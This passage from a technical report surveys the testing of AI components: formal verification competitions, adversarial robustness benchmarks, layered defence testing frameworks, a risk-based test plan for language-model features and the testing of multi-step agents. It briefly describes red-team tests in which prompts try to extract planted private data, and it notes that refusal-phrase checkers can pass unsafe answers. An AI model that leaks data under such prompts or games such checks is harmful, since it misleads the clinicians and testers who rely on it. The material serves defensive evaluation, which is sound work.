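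One remedy is to split the region. If x₁ is at most 0.5, then h₂ is at most 0.5 and y is at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1. If x₁ is at least 0.5, then h₁ is at least 0.5 and y is at least 0.5 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.1. Both halves are safe, which completes the proof. Repeated splitting is called branch and bound.

Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network in place of plain numbers. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₂ is never greater than (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Putting this into the equation for y gives

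y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.1

so y is at least 0.1, without any splitting. This is linear bound propagation.

In a deep network, the looseness usually grows from layer to layer, and the computation needed for splitting rises quickly with the number of inputs. Halving each of five inputs once produces 32 boxes, but halving each of 3,072 inputs produces about 10⁹²⁵. For large networks, verifiers therefore tend to split on individual neurons, treating the case where a ReLU outputs zero separately from the case where it passes its input on.

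### From collision avoidance to image networks

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 verifiers performed on a shared set of problems. The best-known problem is ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs describing the state of the aircraft. A property to verify might be that a network never advises flying straight on when another aircraft is approaching head-on.

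Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers completed all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, about a quarter of the total. Hazard analysis is needed to determine whether these violations would endanger an aircraft.

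The competition has grown since 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams took part that year and the main track had 16 sets of problems. In 2026 the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

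| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Predictors of aircraft part wear | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
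| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it has only 18 problems, and some of them allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller but contain operations that are much harder to bound than ReLU. No verifier proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers, whose weights and internal signals are mostly restricted to +1 and −1.

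These shares are a poor guide to how well a verifier would do on ordinary images. The researchers who supplied the transformer and CIFAR-100 problems removed the cases that a simple method could prove, which lowers the scores. But they also made the transformers unusually shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them at all.

#### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. Eight of the 13 competing verifiers returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94 such errors, and α,β-CROWN made one. The runner-up, vibecheck, made none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

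A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the vision transformer set, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may not expose false proofs. It contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so a program that always printed "proved" would have received the same score. ACT also made ten errors on other sets.

Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Computers round numbers, so a result close to the boundary can change with the software that runs the network. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a team that relies on a proof for a safety claim should at least repeat the proof with an unrelated verifier.

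### Searching for failures

When a proof isn't feasible, a team can search for counterexamples. Search-based testing uses the result of each test to choose the next one. If a detector's confidence drops when a simulated pedestrian walks faster, the software tries a still faster pedestrian, perhaps against a darker background, and continues until the detector fails or time runs out. The Department of Defense notes that tools for this kind of automated search need an accredited simulator. Because the tools rely on a simulation, a failure they find may come from the simulation rather than the detector.

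A confirmed failure disproves the claim that the component always works, but it does not give a failure rate, because the software searched for failures instead of sampling inputs from the operational profile. If the search finds no failure, a better search might still find one.

RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, tests how well models withstand small pixel changes. It runs the same set of attacks on every model, some of which use the model's internal values and some only its outputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Since a stronger attack might succeed where these fail, robust accuracy is an upper limit on the share of images the model would classify correctly under every such change.

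In 2025, the National Academies wrote that researchers had not been able to get much above 70% on this benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the most robust classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 8/255, although a figure caption in the same paper puts the maximum at 64%. At 75.28%, the classifier is still wrong on about a quarter of the images under attack, including those it gets wrong without an attack. The average for the 98 models in this comparison, the newest of which date from 2024, is 53%.

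Robust classifiers also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. The same classifier is right on 93.6% of them, about 6 percentage points below the best conventional model's 99.5%, and makes roughly 13 times as many errors. Part of the difference comes from the design of the networks, but when Bunzel compared robust models with conventional ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss on this benchmark was still 7.6 points. That loss may not be worth accepting in a pedestrian detector that encounters rain every week but is rarely attacked. Accuracy can also drop for an object that matters, as it did for the underwater vehicle in the previous section, whose detector got worse at finding its docking cage after adversarial training.

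Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the result. It is a lower limit, and much lower than the attack figures. Ladner and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to make proofs easier. One of them classifies 83.5% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same design fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

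Some of this gap reflects the verifier's limits. At 2/255, a wider version of the network has a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. If most of those unsolved cases are stable, the wider network is more robust.

### "There is a pedestrian" is not a formula

These figures all concern small pixel changes, which cause few of the dangerous errors described so far. SMIRK's network missed partly hidden people and a child figure absent from its training data. Fog changes large parts of an image by far more than 8 steps. A team could prove that its detector is stable around every test image and still have a car that fails to brake for a child.

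Local robustness also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. A program that always outputs "no pedestrian" is robust, since no change to the image affects its output. To show that the answer is right, the proof needs a correct label for the original image, which a person has to supply. Even then, the proof covers only images that differ very slightly from the original, and the next photograph from the same camera will almost certainly differ by more than that.

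Ideally, engineers would prove that the detector reports a person whenever one is in the car's path. That would require a definition of a person in terms of pixels, which nobody knows how to write (see the opening section). The National Academies also point out that existing proofs cover very restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large deep networks, and conclude that verification has to rely on testing. The VGGNet16 results slightly weaken the argument about scale, but faster verifiers do not supply the missing definition.

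For object detectors, researchers can prove something slightly closer to the desired property. One of the competition's problem sets uses a reduced version of the detector YOLO and requires that at least one of its boxes still identifies the object after any permitted change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, but each case still begins with a known image of a known object.

### Proofs about physical quantities

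Another reply to the objection is to replace pixel changes with changes in physical quantities, such as camera position. In a problem set called MetaRoom, the camera in a simulated room moves or turns slightly, and the classifier must keep identifying the same object. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in 6. However, the permitted movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. For the competition, the researchers also converted each movement into a separate range for every pixel, so the region includes many images that no camera position could produce. Some of the counterexamples may therefore be impossible in practice.

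Verifiers can handle larger changes to an image if a second network generates it. In one set of cases, an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The researchers placed an image generator in front of the steering network and treated the two as one network with four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier can therefore work with metres and degrees, without a definition of what a taxiway looks like. The property requires the steering output to stay close to a simple formula, and α,β-CROWN proved it in 59 of 60 cases.

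In a similar set, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the chosen value. α,β-CROWN proved this in only 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Overestimating the distance is one of the critical errors for a car's planner, so this property is much more closely related to a hazard than robustness to a change of a few brightness steps.

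In principle, a generator could also have an input for fog density. But the proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce. It would not cover real fog that looks different from the generated fog, or people in wheelchairs if the generator never draws them. Engineers would have to compare the generated images with real ones, so they would still need to collect test data.

Proofs are most useful for networks that don't process images. A controller for a small drone may have six inputs, such as position and speed, and engineers can write its safety requirements in terms of those inputs. In one set of test cases, the goal is to show that the drone settles into a stable state. To do this, engineers try to prove that a function similar to energy keeps falling as the drone moves. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 80 cases, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. Another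 set covers common control tasks, where the goal is to prove that a system that starts in a safe state will always remain in one. The proof has to hold for every state within the stated bounds. The verifier proved six of these cases and disproved six.

Such proofs reduce the number of random tests, as described in the previous section. They also make it possible to build a simple backup controller with proven behaviour, which can take over when a more complex network is unreliable.

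The proofs still depend on a description of the physical system. In the drone example, the proof uses a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so it does not cover a gust of wind that this network does not represent. The controller also needs correct inputs. If a sensor reports another aircraft on the wrong side, a collision-avoidance network can satisfy every property that engineers have proved and still advise a turn towards that aircraft.

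## Testing in layers, from the model to the system in use

A proof or an image test covers only the AI component. In a car, it leaves out the software between the network and the brakes, the brakes, and the driver. Engineers therefore test the component by itself, then with the parts around it, and finally in the complete system with people using it. Each step makes the tests more realistic, but also more expensive and their failures harder to explain.

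### Where the hierarchy comes from

Aerospace engineers developed a hierarchy of this kind in the 1990s to check computer simulations of airflow. A simulation of a whole aircraft can match a flight test by luck when two errors cancel out. For example, if it overestimates the wing's drag and underestimates the fuselage's by the same amount, the total is correct, but changing the wing can upset that balance and make the total wrong.

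To avoid this, engineers compare the simulation with measurements in stages. They begin with unit problems, such as air flowing over a flat plate, which involve one physical effect that they can measure precisely. They then move to subsystems, such as a wing with its flaps, where several effects interact. They leave the complete aircraft until last, because they can run only a few flight tests and can't control the weather during them.

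Testers of AI components face the same trade-off. They can run a detector on thousands of labelled images but only a few dozen times on a test track. They learn less from the lower levels than an aerodynamicist does, because air obeys the same laws over a plate and over a wing, while a network that handles one kind of image well may fail on another.

Military testers also divide tests by purpose. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on the US Department of the Air Force, developmental testing checks components, subsystems and their integration against technical specifications. Operational testing focuses on tactics and how crews will use the system.

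### The four defence frameworks

In May 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced four frameworks for testing systems that contain AI. They cover the model, systems integration, human-system integration and operational testing. They might apply to a pedestrian detector as follows.

| Layer | What engineers test | With what | What they can find | What they can miss |
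|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The network alone | Labelled images kept out of training | Groups of people that the network misses | Delays, and the effect of a miss on braking |
| Systems integration | The network with the camera, radar, tracker and brakes | Recorded drives and a simulator | Mismatched data, late outputs, lost tracks | Drivers' behaviour, and anything the simulator leaves out |
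| Human-system integration | The car with a driver | A driving simulator or test track | Drivers who look away or misread a warning | Habits that take months to form |
| Operational | The complete car in its intended setting | Trials on real roads | Unforeseen combinations of conditions | Rare failures, because trials are few |

#### Data for the model layer

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests of military systems with AI, and distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the model on a training set and tune its settings on a validation set. They share a test set with the testers, so that both evaluate the model in the same way. The testers also keep an independent test set that the developers never receive. This set shares no examples with the other three. It must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions and allow for erroneous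 inputs. For the pedestrian detector, it could contain images from a region missing from the training data and images taken through a dirty lens.

The manual suggests two ways to judge whether test data are adequate. Testers can measure how much the data differ from the training set and check whether they contain the combinations of conditions that occur in use. A set with 500 images at dusk and 500 of people in wheelchairs may include no wheelchair at dusk. Combinatorial testing, one of the techniques the manual recommends, covers such combinations with few tests. For example, ten conditions that can each be present or absent form 45 pairs with four combinations each, or 180 in total. Each scene covers 45 of these, and six well-chosen scenes can cover all 180. However, six scenes would reveal only gross weaknesses and could not establish a failure rate.

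#### Joining the parts

Under the manual, a programme "may include" tests of the standalone model but "must include" tests of the integrated system. The Department of Defense's guidebook, which summarises the four frameworks, advises testers to characterise the AI component fully and make sure the rest of the system is stable before they connect the two. They should then integrate in small steps. If a team connects everything at once and the car brakes late, any part could be causing the delay.

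At each step, the testers check five properties. Functionality means that the detector still finds people once it is part of the car, and reliability means that it keeps doing so for a stated time. For security, the testers look for weak links that an attacker could use. They also check compatibility, which means that the detector runs properly on the car's computer, and interoperability, which means that the tracker can still use the detector's output when a new version arrives. According to the guidebook, several AI components may have to be trained together before they are compatible.

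#### People in the test

Human-system tests measure what users understand about the system and how they act on it. The guidebook advises comparing users' trust in each condition with the system's performance in that condition. If drivers trust the detector as much in fog as in sunshine, even though it misses far more people in fog, their trust is badly calibrated. The guidebook also recommends that testers not rely only on asking users how aware they feel of their surroundings. A tester could, for example, pause a driving simulator and ask where the nearest pedestrian is.

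The participants have to resemble the eventual users. The guidebook warns against using engineers, contractors or "golden" crews to assess training, because they know the system too well. It also lists two subjects with no ready-made measurements: the effect of a system's explanations on decisions, and emergent behaviour, the unexpected behaviour that arises when the parts of a system interact with each other, with other systems or with people.

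#### Tests under real conditions

The guidebook says that testing should reflect operating conditions from development onward, because a model can behave very differently in a laboratory and in use. A model trained on unrepresentative data may appear effective if the test data are unrepresentative in the same way. Results from a few test points cannot reliably predict how a learned model performs between them, so the guidebook suggests prioritizing extreme cases and conditions with few training examples. Such tests are good for finding weaknesses, but engineers would have to reweight the results to estimate a failure rate.

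### The TRAITES hierarchy

Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025), in *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, present a different set of layers, developed at Virginia Tech:

1. **Existing system and application domain.** Engineers test the ordinary hardware and software and establish how they will know the correct answer for each test.
2. **Learning component.** They test the part that gets its behaviour from data.
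3. **System integration.** They test how this part interacts with other subsystems and with people.
4. **Test schedule.** They decide when to repeat the tests as the model or its surroundings change.

The order of the layers reflects their dependencies. If SMIRK's radar failed to register a person, the software would never pass an image to the network. If annotators mislabel the test images, the measured miss rate will be wrong. The defence frameworks have no separate layer for the existing system, which a team concentrating on the new network could neglect. Lanus and colleagues want testers to focus on what the AI has changed without forgetting the established tests for that kind of system, such as brake tests for a car.

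Including the schedule is useful because a test result becomes outdated when the system changes. But TRAITES puts people and subsystems in the same layer, while the defence frameworks separate them. Separating them seems better for planning, because a test with drivers needs recruited participants and different measurements from a test of data formats.

A team using TRAITES first lists the risks by stage of development, field of use, learning method and interaction with the rest of the system, then looks for tests that reduce each risk. The framework is a recommendation, and the presentation reports no trial in which teams that used it found more faults than other teams.

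### Where to test three failures of a pedestrian detector

After ranking the failures by hazard analysis, a team can assign each one to the cheapest layer of testing that would reveal it. The ranks and limits in this example are invented. The last column gives the number of tests that must run without a failure to give 95% confidence that the limit is met.

| Risk | Failure | Cheapest layer | Limit | Tests |
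|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | The network misses a partly hidden person within braking distance | Model: labelled images | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 encounters |
| Medium | The detection comes too late when the car's computer is busy | Integration: recorded drives replayed on that computer | 1 in 100 | 300 encounters |
| Low | A driver switches the system off after false alarms | Human: driving simulator | 1 in 20 | 60 drivers |

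The team can test for misses on labelled images, where 3,000 encounters are practical. The same number on a test track would take 150 days at 20 runs a day. Late detections don't show up on stored images, because the next image waits until the network has finished, so the team has to test for them on the car's own computer, though it doesn't need the car. The team can also measure the false-alarm rate on images, but it needs drivers to find out how many false alarms they will tolerate. False alarms rank lowest because a driver who switches the system off because of them is still driving an ordinary car.

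The team should also test for the most dangerous failure at higher layers. Suppose it adds 20 track runs with a dummy stepping out from behind a parked van. Twenty successes rule out only miss rates above about 14%, so these runs add almost nothing to the estimate from the images. Instead, they help the team check whether the lower-layer tests were realistic. If the network first detects the dummy at 25 metres on the track but at 40 metres in comparable test images, the team should find out why before relying on the 3,000 encounters.

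### Why passing one layer does not guarantee the next

#### Interfaces

Two parts can each work correctly and still exchange data that one of them misinterprets. The braking formula in the opening section uses the distance from the car's rear axle, which is 4 metres behind its front. If a detector measures from the axle but the braking software treats the figure as the distance from the front bumper, the software overestimates the available room by 4 metres. In the example at 30 km/h, a car that should stop less than a metre short of a person would hit them. Testing the detector and the brakes separately would not reveal the error.

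The model may also change before it is installed in the car. Developers often compress a network to fit on a smaller computer, or convert it to another software format. The manual requires testers to consider the effects of such changes, because results for the original network may not hold for the modified one.

#### Timing

A network can have perfect accuracy on a test set and still produce its outputs too late for the car to brake. The delay can also depend on the scene. If the tracker needs more computing time when more people are in view, the car will react most slowly in a crowded street, where it has the least time to spare.

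#### Feedback from outputs to later inputs

In a moving car, the network's output affects the next image it receives, which doesn't happen in a test on a stored dataset. When the car brakes hard, its nose dips and the camera points lower, which might leave a nearby pedestrian's head out of the image. If the network then fails to detect the person and the car releases the brakes, the nose rises and the network detects the person again. The car could brake and release repeatedly, although the network was right about every test image taken with the car level.

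Suppose two steering networks each set a car's heading 1 degree off for every image. One errs alternately to the left and right, and the other always to the left. On stored images, both have an average absolute error of 1 degree. At 20 metres per second and ten images per second, the alternating network moves the car about 3.5 centimetres to one side and back again. The other moves it about 35 centimetres to the left every second, so without a correction the car leaves the lane within a few seconds. As the car drifts, the camera records views from the edge of the lane, which may be rare in the training data, so the network's errors may grow.

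#### Human reliance

A better component can make a system more dangerous if it leads people to pay less attention. Suppose that a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the driver is inattentive in 10% of encounters. If the two are independent, neither the system nor the driver brakes in 0.1% of encounters. An improved detector misses only 0.5%, but drivers come to trust it and are inattentive in 30% of encounters. The rate at which neither brakes rises to 0.15%, a 50% increase.

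These figures are invented, but the guidebook reports that military users often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks. It recommends evaluating users again after the system enters service. A one-hour session in a driving simulator would probably not reveal this loss of engagement.

### How model scores relate to crashes

Developers use model scores because they take little effort to compute, but the scores are useful for safety only if better scores go with fewer dangerous failures. This is not always the case. In some simulated scenarios, SMIRK's car hit a pedestrian whom the network had recognised at the first opportunity, so improving the network's recall could not have prevented those crashes.

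To measure the relationship, a team can run several versions of a detector through the same simulated scenarios. The following figures are invented.

| Detector | Recall, all pedestrians | Recall within braking distance | Crashes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 97.0% | 31 |
| B | 95% | 98.5% | 14 |
| C | 94% | 99.0% | 9 |
| D | 93% | 98.0% | 22 |
| E | 92% | 99.2% | 12 |

The team ranks the detectors by recall and by crashes, with 1 for the best, and takes the difference d between each detector's two ranks. Spearman's rank correlation for n detectors is then

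ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

A ρ of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite. For recall on all pedestrians, the differences are −4, −1, 2, 0 and 3. Their squares add up to 30, so ρ is 1 − 180/120 = −0.5. The detector with the highest overall recall has the most crashes. For recall within braking distance, the squares add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9.

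Such a pattern is plausible because distant pedestrians dominate overall recall, as they did in the benchmark that Feifel and colleagues examined. But five detectors are too few to establish it, because even unrelated rankings would give a ρ of 0.9 or more by chance in one case out of 24. The relationship may also change with the rest of the car, since a tracker that bridges longer gaps in detection would prevent some crashes without changing recall. A team that has found a good score should therefore recheck it after changing the tracker or the brakes.

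### Validating the simulator

Simulators fill the gap between stored images and road trials, and let engineers test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. Their results are useful only if the simulators resemble the world in the respects that matter. Under the manual, military simulators must go through verification, validation and accreditation. Validation checks that a simulator matches reality closely enough for a particular use, and accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use.

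The hierarchy from aerospace also applies here, because a car simulator consists of several simulations. Engineers can compare the simulated brakes with stopping distances from a test track. If the real car needs 12 metres to stop on a slippery surface and the simulated one needs 10, the simulator will show some collisions as near misses. Engineers can also compare the simulated camera's images with photographs of the same objects in the same light. After checking these parts, they run complete scenarios both on the track and in the simulator.

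For a learned component, simulated and real results should be compared scene by scene as well as on average. Suppose a team photographs 200 scenes, each with a pedestrian, and rebuilds them in the simulator. The detector misses the pedestrian in 10 photographs and in 10 simulated images, so the miss rate is 5% in both. However, only two scenes are missed in both sets, so the simulator fails to reproduce eight of the ten real failures. Engineers who used it to search for weaknesses would mostly be correcting failures that do not occur in reality.

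The guidebook warns that simulators already accredited for conventional systems will probably need new checks before being used with AI. A driving simulator can be realistic enough for human drivers and still have textures or edges that affect a network. According to the guidebook, simulations are not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions. The manual nevertheless relies on simulation for rare and dangerous situations, where live tests may be impossible. Until simulators improve, engineers can use them to find failures and then confirm them on a track, but should be cautious about treating a simulated crash rate as a real one.

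Testers also have to record the simulator's hardware and software versions. An update to how it draws shadows could change a detector's results, and without those records the team might blame the detector.

### What to retest, and when

Lanus and colleagues match the test schedule to how the system changes. A one-time test at the end of development suits a system that stays the same afterwards. Systems with regular updates need periodic tests, for example after each nightly retraining. Faults can go undetected if tests are less frequent than updates. If developers retrain a model every night but test it only on Sundays, six of every seven versions go into use untested.

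Some models keep learning while they operate. Nobody can test such a model after every input, so Lanus and colleagues propose near-continuous testing, in which particular events trigger a test. This requires a baseline. Suppose a detector handles 1,000 independent cases a day and normally raises false alarms in 2% of them. The expected number of false alarms is then 20 a day, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. A common rule is to investigate any daily count more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means 34 or more false alarms.

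The team also has to keep a long enough history to detect slow changes. If the false-alarm rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point every week, it will exceed 7% after a year. A team that compared each week only with the one before would see, on average, one more false alarm per 1,000 cases, far too few to trigger a test. Comparing every week with the original baseline would reveal the trend within a few months.

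Even a model that hasn't changed may need another test, because its surroundings can change. The Department of Defense's manual requires programmes to specify in advance which events will trigger new tests after a system enters service. It mentions new sensors, new data and changing threats. A reasonable plan for the pedestrian detector might look like this.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
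| Retrained network | Image tests for every important condition, then timing and simulated scenarios |
| New camera | The same tests with images from the new camera, plus validation of the simulated camera |
| New brakes | Track and simulator tests, after deriving a new limit on misses |
| New warning sound | Tests with drivers |
| Use in a new region | Image tests with local data, then road trials |

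After retraining, a team needs to test more than the cases that the new version was supposed to improve. Training on more images of children could make the network worse at finding cyclists, or change its confidence scores so that the old threshold is no longer suitable. New brakes, by contrast, do not affect the network's results on images, but they do change how many misses are acceptable.

The guidebook also recommends releasing a system in phases, beginning with selected users or limited functions. Testers and users should agree beforehand on how large a drop in performance will lead to an intervention. The manual calls for ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear.

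### Language models in regulated software

The manual excludes generative AI until suitable test procedures mature. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) proposes such procedures for language models built into products for healthcare and similar fields. Zhou's example is an assistant that answers staff questions about the software they use to run clinical studies. The assistant might give the wrong range of days for a patient's visit, which could lead staff to break the study's rules.

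Zhou divides the product into three layers. The guardrail layer filters the model's inputs and outputs. The orchestration layer finds relevant documents and assembles the prompt, and the system layer controls what users see and what the software records. Zhou then assigns tests to six risks.

| Risk | Main test |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with reference answers from experts |
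| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the assistant must refuse, such as a request for a diagnosis |
| Leaks of private data | Prompts that try to extract invented names and record numbers planted in the documents |
| Bias | Pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as the patient's age |
| Instability after changes | A fixed set of important cases, repeated after every change |
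| Deliberate misuse | Attacks found by testers, which then become permanent tests |

A pass in one layer can hide a failure in another. The filter may correctly let through a question about visit dates, and the model may summarise the retrieved document accurately, but the user still gets a wrong answer if the document is out of date.

Retesting is particularly important because a language model's provider can replace the model while the product's code stays the same. Zhou would repeat the fixed set of cases whenever the model, the prompt template, the retrieval method or a large part of the documents changes. The answers can be worded differently, but they must contain the required facts, and the model must refuse the same requests as before. For high-risk uses, Zhou also suggests a shadow deployment, in which the software records the model's answers alongside normal work and nobody acts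 on them at first.

Some of these checks are easy to automate but can easily pass answers that should fail. A program that searches for typical refusal phrases would accept an answer that begins by declining to give medical advice and then recommends a dose. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations or uses. The framework also sets no pass marks, so a team can use it to decide what to test but has to decide for itself how many failures are acceptable.

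### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent is a system in which a model plans a task, calls other programs, reads their results and decides what to do next. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that testing the parts of an agent cannot establish that its behaviour is acceptable. They describe five ways in which agents depart from the assumptions of simple component testing:

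- The same starting point can lead to different sequences of actions.
- Failures often come from the way the planner, memory, tools and users interact.
- A goal such as "escalate appropriately" has no exact definition that a test could check.
- Outside services, data and people change while the agent works.
- Behaviour can change over time as the agent's memory grows or its software is updated.

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has 50 steps. If errors are independent and none can be repaired, the agent completes the whole task correctly only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The true figure could be higher if the agent notices and corrects its mistakes, or lower if an early mistake enters the agent's memory and distorts every later step. A tester cannot determine which of these will happen from the accuracy per step.

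An agent can also fail when each step is correct given the data it received. For example, it might find a free operating room, check that the surgeon is available and then book the room. If someone else books the room between the first step and the last, the room is double-booked. Testing the search, the calendar and the booking tool separately would not reveal this.

Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on checking such systems and found that 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 mainly with whether results remain valid over time. The top layer in TRAITES therefore has the least research on agents. These figures measure the amount of research, not its quality, and a single reviewer selected the papers. The case studies from medicine, industry and transport are constructed examples, so the argument rests on reasoning rather than on an experiment in which tested parts were combined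 into an agent that failed.

The argument is still convincing within its limits, because interfaces, timing and feedback already cause the same problem in a braking system, and an agent has more of all three. It also builds on established practice. Engineers have long tested whole systems as well as components, and Mirto and colleagues agree that component tests remain necessary. The difference is that testers have to count complete tasks rather than individual steps. To show at 95% confidence that an agent fails fewer than 1% of its tasks, they need about 300 complete and independent tasks without a failure. At 50 steps per task, that is 15,000 steps, but 15,000 correct steps tested separately would not support the same claim.

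## Safeguards against wrong outputs and how well they work in experiments

Testing can't remove every failure, so engineers add safeguards to keep the remaining ones from causing harm. They can restrict where the system operates, improve the model, let it withhold an answer, compare its output with that of other sensors or models, switch to a backup when a monitor raises an alarm, or have a person check the output. Most of these safeguards also make the system stop or slow down more often when nothing is wrong.

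The choice of safeguard depends on why the model is wrong. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few images of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Restricting the car to Europe avoids the Chinese sign, and adding training images should help with the rare one. A sign that the network failed to learn can look ordinary, so a check for unusual images would probably not catch it.

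### Narrowing the operating domain

The simplest safeguard is not to use a model in conditions where it performs badly. This requires limits that the system can measure, such as visibility in metres, rather than a vague condition like "good weather". Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive such limits for a car that parks itself. They start with one hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object, and use a fault tree to trace it to conditions such as fog, darkness and speed. They then give each condition a unit and a set of ranges. Fog, for example, has five levels, from visibility of more than 1,610 metres to less than 60 metres.

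While the car drives, a Bayesian network (a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link) combines these measurements with evidence about the training data, the model's robustness and the tests. It produces a confidence score that changes with the conditions.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also propose learning more precise limits from simulated drives. Their published example shows that engineers need to check these limits. For the same light, visibility and sun angle, one rule places a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain inside the operating domain and another places it outside. Another pair of rules allows driving in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 km but not when it is better, which looks backwards.

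Limits are useful only if the system can detect when it crosses them. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within fixed limits, such as a distance of at most 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. Engineers can verify these simple rules by ordinary methods. But the operating domain also requires clear daylight, and the dataset contains no record of the weather, so the monitor would accept an image taken in fog.

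Dario and colleagues also applied the position and angle limits to their training data. Only 64% of the 12,212 images were inside the limits, and they discarded the rest before training their network. Otherwise, they would have trained it partly on situations it was never supposed to handle.

A system that leaves its operating domain also needs a safe fallback. A landing aircraft can usually climb away and try again, but a car that enters fog on a motorway cannot simply switch off, and stopping in its lane may be more dangerous than continuing slowly.

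### Improving the data and the model

A better model reduces errors without requiring extra stops. New data can fill gaps in the training set but are not the right remedy for every shift between training and use. Hodge and colleagues list faults that cause such a shift, including a blurred camera and a software module that supplies a temperature in the wrong unit. Training the model to tolerate these faults might help, but repairing the camera or correcting the unit removes the cause. Collecting real data on some dangerous situations would put people at risk, so those gaps may remain.

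Improvements can also have side effects, as adversarial training did for the underwater vehicle's detector, and every retrained model needs new tests. Improving the model therefore takes time, and it cannot help with unfamiliar inputs that appear in the meantime.

### Letting the model abstain

A model can abstain, or give no answer, when it is likely to be wrong. The usual method is to reject outputs whose confidence score is below a threshold. This works best if the scores are calibrated, so that about 90% of outputs with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. But neural networks are often overconfident. If only 700 of 1,000 outputs with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, a team that expects 10% errors will get 30%.

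A confidence threshold can separate a classifier's errors from its correct answers only if the scores are lower for the errors. Calibration alone does not ensure this. A classifier that is right 99% of the time and gives every output a confidence of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can pick out its errors because every output has the same score.

Object detectors attach a confidence score only to the objects they report, so if a detector misses a pedestrian, there may be no score to check. To abstain in such cases, the system needs an estimate of whether the detector has missed anything anywhere in the image.

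Engineers can also estimate uncertainty by measuring how much outputs differ between several trained networks, or between repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off. In conformal prediction, they use the model's errors on held-out examples to calculate a range of answers that should contain the right one in, say, 95% of cases. This guarantee weakens under distribution shift, when new inputs differ from the held-out examples.

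#### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

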